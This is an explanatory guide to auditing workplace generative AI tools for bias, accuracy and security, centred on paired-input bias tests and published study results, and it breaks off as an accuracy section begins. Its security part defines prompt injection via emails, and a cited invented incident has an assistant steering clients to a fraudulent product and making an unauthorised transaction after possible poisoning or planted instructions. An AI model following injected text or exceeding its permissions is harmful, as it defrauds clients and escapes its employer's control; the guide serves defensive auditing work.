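# Auditing generative AI tools before workplace deployment: scope, methods and limits

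## What a pre-deployment audit is and what it covers

A pre-deployment audit is a structured examination of a generative AI tool against stated criteria, before staff start to rely on it. It mainly covers bias, accuracy and security, and ends in a report that someone can act on. Generative AI tools produce text, code or images on request. Employers use them to summarise meetings, draft letters, answer staff questions and sort job applications, and some also let them take actions such as sending an email or changing a record.

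Published definitions of auditing overlap a good deal. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a systematic and independent process of obtaining and evaluating evidence about an organisation's actions or a system's properties, and communicating the results to the people concerned. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) emphasises the criteria, describing AI audits as structured evaluations of how well models and methods meet specific requirements. The word "independent" is harder to interpret. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) quotes a definition of a software audit from the IEEE, an engineers' association, that also includes the word, but then proposes audits by a company's own employees. Independence evidently comes in degrees, so readers of an audit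 need to find out how independent it was.

Everyday usage is looser still. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed 58 documents about audits of assembled AI systems. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", and only 19% produced an audit summary or report. Most proposed a method without applying an existing one, which may partly explain these figures.

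A benchmark score is one of three other things that often pass for an audit. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and a score on it is evidence an auditor might use. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that tests yield observations about behaviour under particular conditions, while an auditor has to judge whether the evidence is adequate for a stated objective and state the limits of that judgement. Benchmarks also tend to cover only the model. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI addressed the model and only 3% the full system. Developers can also tune a product to a known test, a risk that Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, illustrate with Volkswagen's diesel scandal.

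A vendor's assurance may rest on careful testing, but the vendor chose the tests and which results to show. Casper and colleagues observed in early 2024 that developers evaluated proprietary systems mostly in-house and disclosed their methods and results selectively.

Compliance checklists help auditors remember what to cover. Raji and colleagues borrow them from aerospace, where they have a proven record, but warn that people can apply them blindly and advise against yes/no questions. For example, an auditor could ask "Which groups did the vendor compare, on what material, and with what result?" instead of "Does the vendor test for bias?", because the answer would give the auditor details to check rather than just a tick.

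### The layers of a workplace tool

For example, an assistant might read staff email and shared files, answer questions about them and draft replies. Staff use it as a single product, but an auditor divides it into three layers, which up to three different organisations control.

| Layer | In the email assistant | Who controls it | "Before deployment" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | The general-purpose model that generates the text | The model's developer | Before the developer releases the model |
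| Vendor's product | The application around the model: standing instructions, document search, filters, the link to the mail server | The vendor | Before the vendor sells the product or a new version of it |
| Employer's configuration | The mailboxes and folders the assistant can open, the employer's own instructions, the rule on whether it may send mail without approval | The employer | Before staff get access |

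Together these layers form the configured tool that staff use. By the time an employer considers buying it, the base model may have been in public use for months and the vendor's product may be running in hundreds of other firms. A vendor can therefore truthfully say that the product passed its tests before deployment, even though those tests took place before this employer's version existed. The employer's own audit is the first chance anyone has to test that version.

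The combination matters because risk depends on use. Raji and colleagues take this point from medical device regulation, where the same algorithm might identify cats or tumours, with drastically different consequences when it errs. An assistant that searches canteen menus needs less scrutiny than the same assistant with access to disciplinary files.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, work through an invented incident similar to the email example. A financial advice firm deploys another company's assistant with a system prompt (standing instructions to the model), a document store, the customer conversation history and a tool for executing transactions. Over several weeks the assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training material,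 a model update, a corrupted entry in the document store, instructions planted in something the assistant read, or weak permission checks on the transaction tool. An audit of the base model before its release could, with luck, have caught the poisoned training material, but not the corrupted entry or the weak permission checks, because neither was part of the model.

Auditors sometimes confuse the model level with the system level. Davis and colleagues point to a published audit of AI systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer. The audit measured only properties of the models, such as sensitivity, but presented its findings as being about the systems.

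Mökander and colleagues introduced a three-layered scheme, but its layers are kinds of audit and do not match the rows of the table. Governance audits examine the company that develops the model: its procedures, lines of accountability and quality control. Model audits examine the model itself, after initial training and before anyone adapts it for a particular use. Application audits examine the products that use the model, and they continue after launch. Findings from each kind of audit inform the others. Nearly everything an employer can examine falls under application audits. Mökander and colleagues also considered governance audits of downstream companies, but understandably left them out because so many scattered firms build on these models. The scheme therefore includes no audit of how those companies make governance decisions, such as which mailboxes the assistant may open.

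### Who carries out the audit

The developer, the vendor or the employer can audit the tool itself. Raji and colleagues designed their framework for a company that audits its own product. A dedicated team of employees examines the product before launch, with direct access to material that outsiders seldom see, and its findings can lead the company to abandon the product. But the team works for the same management as the people who want to launch, and it reports mainly to an internal audience. A paid outside firm is more independent, but it depends on its client for access and for its fee. Regulators, universities and civil-society groups have the least reason to please the company, but all except regulators also tend to have the least access.

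Vadlamani and colleagues describe how access to a model usually depends on who is auditing it. Internal teams can inspect the whole model, third-party auditors get a partial view, regulators get a partial or full view, and outside researchers and ordinary users can only try the system and see what it does. This pattern holds when a company audits a model it built, but the internal team of an employer that has bought an assistant has no more access to the base model than a university researcher does.

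Mixed arrangements are common. Mökander and colleagues want audits to be external yet collaborative, but concede that people can reasonably doubt the independence of a collaborative audit. In the review by Davis and colleagues, nearly two-thirds of the documents described joint audits, with an average of three auditing roles each. It was often unclear who led the work and who was accountable for the outcome. An employer can at least avoid that confusion by naming one responsible person at the start.

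### The steps, in order

Raji and colleagues divide an internal audit into five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An employer that buys a tool can follow much the same order and end with a formal decision and conditions for re-auditing.

**Scope and criteria.** The auditor writes down what is under examination: which version of the product, with which settings, for which users and tasks. Raji and colleagues also ask at this point who might suffer harm and how severely. Then come the criteria. According to Owotogbe and colleagues, a claim that someone can assess names the object, the expected behaviour, the conditions and the threshold for acceptance. "The assistant is accurate" supplies almost none of this. "When the current version summarises email threads of up to 30 messages, at most 2 summaries in 100 contain a wrong name, date or amount" supplies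 all of it. (The numbers are only an illustration; the right threshold depends on what an error would cost.)

Auditors do better to settle their criteria before they see any results. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a non-generative tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the tool's false positives (people wrongly rated as likely to reoffend) and argued that it discriminated against Black defendants. The developer answered that the tool met a different standard of fairness, calibration, under which a given score should correspond to the same risk in every group. The two sides could draw opposite conclusions from the same data because nobody had set the standard beforehand.

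Next the auditor collects the vendor's test reports, the model card (the developer's short summary of a model's purpose and limits), the list of data sources and permissions, the employer's prompts and any record of earlier incidents. The auditor also interviews the people who set the tool up and does what engineers call a failure modes and effects analysis, which means going through the design part by part and listing how each part could fail and how much that would matter.

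Auditors read the documents before testing a tool because the documents show them where to test. Raji and colleagues give the example, again not generative AI, of a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The documentation of its training images showed a fairly even split between men and women, but about 78% of the faces belonged to people aged 45 or under. An auditor who has read this will make sure to test the booth on older people.

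The auditor then runs the tests, if at all possible on the configured tool, with the employer's own settings and realistic documents. Davis and colleagues note that aerospace certification requires evidence at the same level as the fault, so a system-level fault needs a system-level test. Good results from the vendor's demonstration version do not show that the configured tool will perform as well.

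The audit report sets out the scope, criteria, methods and results, and says what the auditor could not examine. Casper and colleagues argue that readers need to know the auditors' access and methods to interpret the results properly. Different readers may need different versions of the report. In the governance audits that Mökander and colleagues describe, management receives the full list of weaknesses, while regulators and downstream developers receive selected evidence.

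Auditors may make recommendations, but the organisation decides, and Raji and colleagues advise finding out early who has the power to respond. The decision is rarely a yes or no. An employer might let an email assistant read and draft messages but not send them, or limit the assistant to one department and block it from accessing personnel files.

Audit evidence goes out of date, and Owotogbe and colleagues mention changes in the data, the model and the conditions of use as causes. For the email assistant, sensible triggers for a new audit would be a new base model, a new document store, permission to send mail, a new group of users or a serious incident. The employer controls most of these and will notice them. It may miss a new base model, because providers sometimes update models silently, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn. The purchase contract should therefore require the provider to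 give notice of model updates.

### What the auditor asks

Auditors check for **bias** by examining whether the tool treats people differently, or works less well for them, because of characteristics such as sex, ethnicity, age or disability. Bias in a CV sorter could affect who gets an interview. The harm from the email assistant would be subtler. For example, its summaries might make complaints from some colleagues sound less reasonable than the same complaints from others.

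To assess **accuracy**, the auditor asks how often the tool's output is right on the tasks this workplace will give it, and how bad the errors are. Mökander and colleagues distinguish the average frequency of falsehoods from the severity of the worst ones, and a tool can do well on one and badly on the other.

A **security** audit checks whether someone can make the tool reveal information or take actions that it should not. A particular concern is prompt injection, an attack in which text the tool reads, such as an email, contains instructions that the tool then follows. An email assistant is exposed to this attack because strangers can send it text by emailing the staff.

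Most audits should also include privacy and documentation checks. For privacy, the auditor traces what personal data the tool takes in, stores, passes on and infers. Mökander and colleagues distinguish two privacy risks. The first is that a model may have memorised personal details from its training data, which auditors can test for in the model itself if they also have the training data. The second is that a tool may correctly infer sensitive facts about its users, and auditors can assess some of that risk only by auditing the application. For documentation, the auditor checks whether the required documents exist, agree with one another and describe the tool being audited.

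An audit could cover many more qualities. Davis and colleagues counted 33 across their 58 documents, with about seven per document and 18 in one. Technical performance appeared in 69% of the documents and lack of bias in 45%. An employer with a limited budget will probably learn more from testing three qualities thoroughly than from testing 18 superficially.

### What the auditor can see

Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. With *black-box access*, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. *Grey-box access* adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible outputs or some of its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes). With *white-box access*, the auditor has full access to the model's internal computations and its weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), and can train the model further.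 *Outside-the-box access* covers training data, code, documentation, logs and the developer's internal test results.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that white-box access typically leaves out training data. An auditor can therefore have all of a model's weights and still know nothing about its training data, so these kinds of access can't be ranked simply from least to most. The paper also argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, since it provides concrete evidence about the specific system. Casper and colleagues agree that black-box access is useful but think it falls well short of what a rigorous audit needs.

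An employer that deploys someone else's model usually has the logs, the prompts, the document stores and the records of what the tool did, but not the weights or the training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this "grey-box" access and consider it the most common situation in practice. Under Casper and colleagues' definitions, it is black-box access to the model plus outside-the-box access to the employer's own layer. Mökander and colleagues use "white-box" differently, to mean privileged access to a developer's facilities, documents, staff and training data. Because the labels are used inconsistently, an audit report should list what the auditors had access to instead of relying on them.

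Even the employer's share can be incomplete. Dehghantanha and Homayoun mention investigators who have logs but no system prompts, or transcripts but no document store. Davis and colleagues describe an ethics audit of AI development at AstraZeneca, a large drug maker, where reliance on outside partners for training data and models limited what the company and its auditors could examine.

### Who requires audits as of December 2026

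The EU's AI Act classes tools for recruiting and managing workers as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. The high-risk rules include requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In July 2026 the European Union postponed these rules for employment tools from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Tools already on the market by then will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The Act will not require an outside auditor for employment tools. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, providers assess these tools through internal control. Among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, the July amendment still reserves outside assessment bodies for biometric systems.

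In the United States, New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. California and Illinois have rules on automated decisions and AI in employment but do not require audits. California's civil-rights regulations, which took effect on 1 October 2025, make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant in discrimination cases. An Illinois law that took effect on 1 January 2026 bars employers from using AI that has discriminatory effects and requires them to notify workers.

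The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and concerns AI developers, not employers.

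## Testing for bias with paired inputs

An auditor can test whether a tool treats people differently because of their sex or ethnicity by giving it two documents that differ only in a cue to that characteristic, such as the name at the top of a CV, and comparing the outputs. This paired-input test needs only black-box access, so an employer can run it without the vendor's help on a tool it has bought.

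Social scientists developed the method to study human employers and call it a correspondence experiment. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, describe two of the best-known examples. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that invented résumés sent to employers in Boston and Chicago received 50% more callbacks (invitations to the next stage) under distinctively White names than under distinctively Black names. In 2022 Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters reported on about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies, and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of White names. The experiment is much easier with a language model, because a recruiter would notice the same résumé arriving under two names, while a model that handles each request separately keeps no memory of the first version.

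### Building the pairs

The auditor first chooses a cue to signal race or sex. Most studies use names, sometimes with matching pronouns and titles. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, changed all three in real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, using twenty pairs of first and last names for each combination of race and sex. They then asked the models to state each applicant's race and sex, and in most cases the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time. Without a check like this, an auditor can't tell whether a model ignored race or failed to recognize the cue.

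Paired inputs should differ only in the attribute being tested, which takes more than a search-and-replace. A CV with a man's name and a degree from a women's college is contradictory, so Gaebler and colleagues replaced every applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities and masked references to husbands and wives. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of models that judge how urgently emergency patients need care, left out 22 cases in which a swap made no medical sense, such as complaints related to pregnancy. As a control, it also replaced names with others from the same group, such as Keisha with Aaliyah. If that changes the output as much as giving Keisha a man's name does, gender is probably not the explanation.

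The auditor also has to repeat some calls, because a model can answer the same question differently each time and the auditor needs to know how much the output varies when nothing has changed. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) measured this by resubmitting 300 essays for feedback with the same gender cues. Many researchers set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, but Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, warn that even this does not make the output fully repeatable. In a workplace audit it makes more sense to leave the temperature at the product's setting and run each pair several times.

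Finally, the auditor compares the outputs. If the tool accepts or rejects people, the auditor compares selection rates. If it produces scores, the auditor compares the averages. Written text needs a separate method.

### Measuring the gap

The usual measure for selections is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny. The ratio takes no account of how many people it rests on. For that, auditors can use a two-sample z-test:

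z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their sizes, and p is the overall selection rate. The denominator is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce. By convention a gap is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because a tool that treated both groups alike would produce such a large gap less than 5% of the time.

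The rule and the test can disagree, as two invented examples show.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio | Size of z | Four-fifths rule | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large sample | 420 of 1,000 | 480 of 1,000 | 0.875 | about 2.7 | Passes | Yes |
| Small sample | 10 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 0.71 | about 1.3 | Fails | No |

In the large sample p is 0.45, so chance would typically produce a gap of about √(0.45 × 0.55 × 0.002) = 0.022. The actual gap, 0.06, is 2.7 times as big and almost certainly real, though modest. The gap in the small sample looks much worse, but two more selections from group A would lift the ratio to 0.86. An auditor should therefore report the ratio, the test and the raw counts. Small samples are sometimes unavoidable with real applicants, but an auditor can easily add pairs to a paired-input test, so there is rarely a good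 reason to stop at 20.

The z-test assumes two separate groups of people. In a paired-input test the same CVs appear on both sides, so differences between strong and weak CVs cancel out. A test that ignores the pairing treats those differences as noise and can miss a real effect. McNemar's test avoids this by using only the pairs in which the two versions got different decisions:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

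Here b is the number of pairs in which the tool selected only the first version, and c the number in which it selected only the second. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

The choice of statistical test can change the conclusion. Gao and colleagues gave Google's Gemma-4-31B 24,024 pairs of candidates, and the model's answer was yes for 53% of candidates. The gap between Black and White names was only 0.67 percentage points, which is not significant in a two-sample test (z of about 1.5). But the name changed the decision in just 547 pairs, 354 in favour of the Black name and 193 in favour of the White one. McNemar's test, which uses only those 547 pairs, gives a statistic of about 47, far above the threshold for significance.

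For scores, the equivalent is a paired t-test, which divides the average difference within pairs by its standard error (the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of pairs). *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports 2,976 comparisons on Japanese résumés, in which five models gave women's names an average of 0.16 points more than men's. That is a small effect, about a fifth of a standard deviation of the differences, but with so large a sample it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Standardised figures like this need care because, as *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) points out, a model that gives nearly the same score every time has a tiny standard deviation, and dividing by it can make even a moderate difference in points look enormous.

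Auditors also calculate impact ratios from real applicants, as New York City's Local Law 144 requires, but a gap between groups may reflect differences in qualifications. The result can also depend on the pass mark. When Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real teaching applicants from 1 to 5, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White applicants if only a 5 counted as selection. White applicants did better if a 4 was enough, and the groups hardly differed if a 3 was enough. These estimates were imprecise, and separating the model's behaviour from the applicants' merits required a paired-input test.

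A paired test has the opposite weakness. If both versions of each CV had the same career break, for example, the test would miss a tool that marks down career breaks, even though such a tool might well disadvantage women. An employer with enough real applicants should use both methods.

### What the main audits found

The 2024 audits covered models that developers have since replaced, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each of the 801 applications, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, and gave them to eight models. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. The researchers tried variations only on GPT-3.5, where the pattern persisted when they reworded the prompt and when they added an instruction to follow anti-discrimination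 guidelines. Wang and Wu (2024) reported in *JobFair* that seven of ten models showed significant bias against men in at least one industry.

Another 2024 audit, Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found the opposite pattern. It tested non-generative models, which turn text into numbers so that software can match résumés to jobs, using more than 500 public résumés and nine occupations. According to the University of Washington, the models favoured White-associated names 85% of the time and never preferred a Black man's name to a White man's.

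An, Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024; final version 2025). The résumés were not matched pairs, but the researchers assigned qualifications at random, so the differences average out over so many résumés. They report in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) that, compared with White men, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave Black women 0.38 points more, White women 0.22 more and Black men 0.30 less. All five models favoured women, and most penalised Black men.

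Score differences of less than a point can change who passes when applicants are near the pass mark. With the mark at 80, which about 35% of applicants reached, the researchers estimated that Black women's chances of advancing would rise by 1.7 percentage points and Black men's would fall by 1.4, relative to White men. If 35% of White men pass, the impact ratio between Black men and Black women is about 0.92, so the tool would easily satisfy the four-fifths rule even though its scores depend on race and sex.

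Gao and colleagues stayed closer to the original experiments with employers. They matched invented candidates to 6,006 real job advertisements and asked 14 models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, for a yes-or-no decision on each candidate. Only the oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White names, by 2.1 percentage points. The others either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model to significantly favour men. Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, returned a yes for women 5.8 points more often than for men. Since it returned a yes for only about a quarter of candidates, that implies an impact ratio of roughly 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold.

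More recent models have produced smaller gaps in at least one careful test. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions or ranked four applications at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, 36 tests of an unbiased model would produce nearly two false positives on average. In hiring, the models rated applications with Black names about 0.05 points higher but shortlisted them 0.2 percentage points less often.

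When four applications differed only in a name that signalled race, the models always ranked them equal. They also tied every set that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The instructions allowed ties and the applications were otherwise identical, so the ties don't show whether the models are racially biased.

Vohra and Ravikiran therefore used sets of applications that differed in quality and rotated the names among them. In these sets, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average. In standardised units this was 0.094, against 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, although the data can't establish which of the two is larger. If an employer's system submits candidates alphabetically, people with surnames early in the alphabet may get an advantage that comparing names by race would not reveal. Shuffling the order and testing whether the results hold takes little effort.

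Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps to see how small a gap their ranking test could detect. The test measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. With extra data, they ruled out a penalty of more than about 0.05 places for Black names in hiring. Small penalties remain possible for loans and emergency care.

Auditors have also begun to look beyond hiring. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) used a US time-use survey to generate everyday decisions, such as whether to take a preprinted name tag or make one. They had GPT-5.4 play 20 characters from each group and compared the choices by race, gender identity and political ideology. Although the situation stays the same, this is not a strict paired-input test, because the characters' backgrounds and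 personalities vary and the model acts as the person instead of judging one.

The researchers collected 506 cases in which groups chose differently. For example, all the non-binary characters made their own name tags, and only 25% of the very conservative characters completed the census online, while all the other characters did. In nearly half the cases, all 20 members of at least one group made the same choice. If an employer gives staff an assistant that acts for them, this kind of stereotyping could affect many small decisions that nobody would think to audit.

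The 506 cases don't show how common such bias is, because the researchers kept only scenarios with a significant gap and let the model try again up to three times. With four attempts at a 5% threshold, the chance of finding a "significant" gap where there is none is about 19%. But chance is unlikely to explain most of the cases. When the researchers reran 306 of them on two other models, the order of the groups was the same in more than 90%.

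Next, 500 Americans made 8,010 choices between pairs of cases, picking the one that more deserved review. They gave priority to high-stakes decisions and to unanimous groups. But when different people compared the same pair, they chose the same case only 53% of the time, and some dismissed a disparity because it matched a stereotype they believed. Crowds can help an auditor find cases to examine, but they are poor at judging which cases are harmless.

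### Why the findings disagree

The age of the model explains part of the disagreement. In Gao and colleagues' data, OpenAI's models favoured White names in 2023 and Black names in 2024, and showed no significant gap in 2026. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) suggest in the published version of their study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, that the preference for women and non-White candidates comes from post-training, the later stage of training in which developers try to correct bias, among other things. This is plausible but unproven, since outsiders can't see what the developers did.

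Model age can't fully explain the differences, because researchers have reached opposite conclusions about the same model. GPT-3.5 gave Black women the highest scores in An and colleagues' study, yet it favoured White and male candidates when Gao and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no answer. In that test it accepted 91% of candidates, so names could only affect the outcome for those it might otherwise have rejected, whereas scores can show differences between candidates at every level. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) also cites two models that preferred women when choosing among candidates but gave them lower salaries than equally qualified men.

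Lukk suspected the form of the question was responsible, and tested this with requests for charitable aid. When 14 models rated requests one at a time on a scale of 1 to 5, Black claimants had a tiny advantage of 0.09 points over White ones, and Hispanic and Asian claimants also had an advantage. When the models ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants instead had a tiny disadvantage, coming 0.067 places lower than White ones.

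Results also differed when the comparison was less obvious. Asked to divide $10,000 among people whose requests were identical except for their names, most models split the money equally, and the average racial gap was $36. When the requests also differed in other ways, the gap rose to $121. The models may have recognised the first version as a bias test. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models in a separate session what a request had been for, and the models described 89% of the obvious comparisons as fairness tests, but only 2% of the disguised ones. That doesn't prove that recognition changes the results, because the obvious tests were always the ones with otherwise identical requests, and either feature could explain the smaller gap.

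Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurred in hiring, lending and emergency care, and found that it did not. With Lukk's own materials, they found gaps in the same directions, but these were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The form of the question can therefore matter, but nobody can yet predict when it will. An employer does not have to resolve this if its audit uses the tool the way the workplace will. If its CV sorter ranks candidates in batches of ten, the audit should do the same, because a clean result for individual ratings would not show that the rankings are unbiased.

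Some of the apparent differences in size between these gaps come from measuring them in percentage points. Gao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.1 percentage points exceeds the 1.6 that Kline and colleagues found among employers. But the model gave a positive answer for nearly every applicant, so its impact ratio was about 0.98. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, the two groups' callback rates were 9.7% and 6.5%, a gap of 3.2 points and a ratio of about 0.67. In relative terms, the employers in that study discriminated far more than the model did.

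### Bias in written output

Many workplace tools summarise, draft or describe rather than select people, and bias can appear in what they leave out or how they phrase it. Paired inputs work in the same way for these tools, but the auditor needs a method of comparing the texts they produce.

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) is a good model for such an audit. Social workers in England write long notes on the needs of older people, and some councils and care providers now use language models to summarise these notes. Rickman took real notes on 617 people from a London council and used Meta's Llama 3 to produce a male and a female version of each. Rickman had already removed notes that would not describe a comparable situation after the gender was swapped, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence. Rickman then used software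 to check that both versions had the same number of sentences and words per sentence.

Four models summarised every version at six maximum lengths, which produced 29,616 summaries. BART and T5, both from 2019, served as a baseline. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma came out in 2024.

Rickman compared the summaries in three ways. The first used software to score how positive each summary was. Rickman first tested three sentiment programs on the original notes and dropped one because it scored the male and female versions differently. Both remaining programs rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than those of men, but their scores hardly correlated, which suggests that auditors shouldn't rely heavily on sentiment scores. The second comparison counted words on a theme such as physical health, and the third counted every word separately.

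The word counts were more informative. Gemma used 15,065 words about physical health for men and 14,391 for women, a difference of nearly 5%, and the gap for mental health was about 8%. It more often described men as having a "complex" medical history, and 18 of its 19 uses of "disabled" referred to men. It more often described women as managing "despite" their difficulties. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications". Rickman searched the summaries for diagnoses that were not in the original notes and found only 18 in about 1.6 million checks, so Gemma was mostly omitting women's problems rather than inventing problems for men.

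Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any of these measures, so the choice of model mattered a great deal. The method can be applied to a current product, but the results cannot, because both models are now old and were small for their time, and the notes were no more than 500 words long. Rickman did not test whether the summaries would change anyone's care, but warns against assuming that an in-person assessment would fully correct a misleading first impression. In a hiring experiment at the University of Washington, 528 participants largely mirrored the racial bias in an AI system's recommendations.

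Newer evidence is more limited. In *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-5.0 to write 30 pairs of letters for would-be surgeons called Hannah or Eric. The letters were about equally long and used similar amounts of language about leadership and achievement. Hannah's letters contained more personal pronouns, auxiliary verbs and words about communication.

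Mao and colleagues' claim that these differences are systematic rests on weak evidence. Excluding two measures that simply counted male and female words, they compared 30, of which one or two would be expected to differ by chance at the 5% level. Three did, and none would survive a standard correction for the number of tests. When the researchers repeated the exercise with the name Alex and changed only the pronouns, all three differences disappeared and a new one appeared, in words about helping others. With thirty pairs, the study could detect only medium-sized or larger effects, so it is fair to conclude that ChatGPT showed no large bias in this task, though it may have a small one.

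Other studies suggest more things an auditor could count. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) sorted the adjectives that models used about candidates with matched résumés. In one setting, words conveying warmth made up 5.6% of GPT-3.5's adjectives for Hispanic women and 3.9% of those for Hispanic men. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) had psychologists read models' summaries of people's life stories. Among other problems, the summaries emphasised work for Black women and leisure for White women, a difference that a sentiment score would probably miss. For a simpler check, *HALF* (2025) uses 683 pairs of news articles with a male or female main character and checks whether a one-sentence summary still names the person. An employer could similarly count how often summaries of its meeting notes credit an idea to the colleague who had it.

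### Objections to the method

Names are a weak cue to identity, which people also reveal in many other ways. *It's How You Ask* (2026) found that differences in writing style associated with men and women influenced models more than explicit markers such as names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone. Names also hint at social class, which an auditor can't easily separate from race.

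This objection weakens findings of no bias more than findings of bias. If changing a name changes the decision, the tool has a problem, even if the name is a weak cue. If the decision stays the same, the test shows only that names make no difference, and the auditor should also vary other information the tool will receive, such as pronouns, membership of a women's network or the style of a cover letter. For the same reason, hiding names is not a reliable remedy. After Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the real applications, software could still predict applicants' race and sex quite accurately, and the impact ratios hardly changed.

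Critics can also say that invented résumés are unrealistic. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic profiles for each type of decision, and Gao and colleagues presented candidates as structured data fields, which look little like a real CV. Auditors can instead start from real documents, as Gaebler and colleagues did with job applications and Rickman did with care records. Employers have an advantage over most researchers here because they can use their own past applications and meeting notes, if data protection rules allow it.

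Realistic documents vary more, though, which makes it easier to confuse their quality with the effect of a name. Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made this mistake. In a side test with reworded instructions, applications with Black names appeared to be rated 0.32 points lower, until the researchers noticed that those names were on weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01. Using real documents in strict pairs gives an auditor most of the realism without this risk. A smaller set of disguised comparisons can then show whether the results depend on the test being obvious.

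The objection about averages is the most serious for an employer, because an average gap of zero can hide many unequal decisions. In An and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the advantage for Black women and the penalty for Black men nearly cancel out, so an auditor who compared only Black and White candidates would have found a difference of about 0.07 points on a 100-point scale. *Fairness Is Not Enough* also reports effects that varied by platform, résumé type and combination of race and sex. Pooling results across jobs can hide gaps in the same way. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found no overall difference in scores between surnames, but did find examples of differences for particular combinations of model and job.

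Individual decisions can be even less stable than group averages. In Gao and colleagues' figures for OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b, the racial gap was only 0.16 percentage points and not significant, yet the two versions got different decisions in 2,803 of the 24,024 pairs. The model accepted only about 13% of candidates, so nearly half of those it accepted were paired with an identically qualified candidate it rejected. These differences favoured Black and White names about equally often, but the rejected candidates would still be harmed.

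An auditor can address much of this by reporting the number of changed decisions as well as the average gap, and by breaking the results down by sex and race together and by job. More breakdowns mean more false alarms, so the auditor should choose them in advance and correct for their number. Running identical CVs twice helps separate the effect of names from ordinary inconsistency. If a tool's decisions change just as often when the name stays the same, names are probably not the cause, but the employer has still learned that the decisions are partly random.

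## Testing accuracy against known answers

Paired inputs test whether a tool treats people consistently. To test whether its answers are right, an auditor instead gives the configured tool a set of tasks, compares its output with reference answers that experts have agreed on, and counts the errors. Like paired-input testing, this needs only black-box access.

### Building the test

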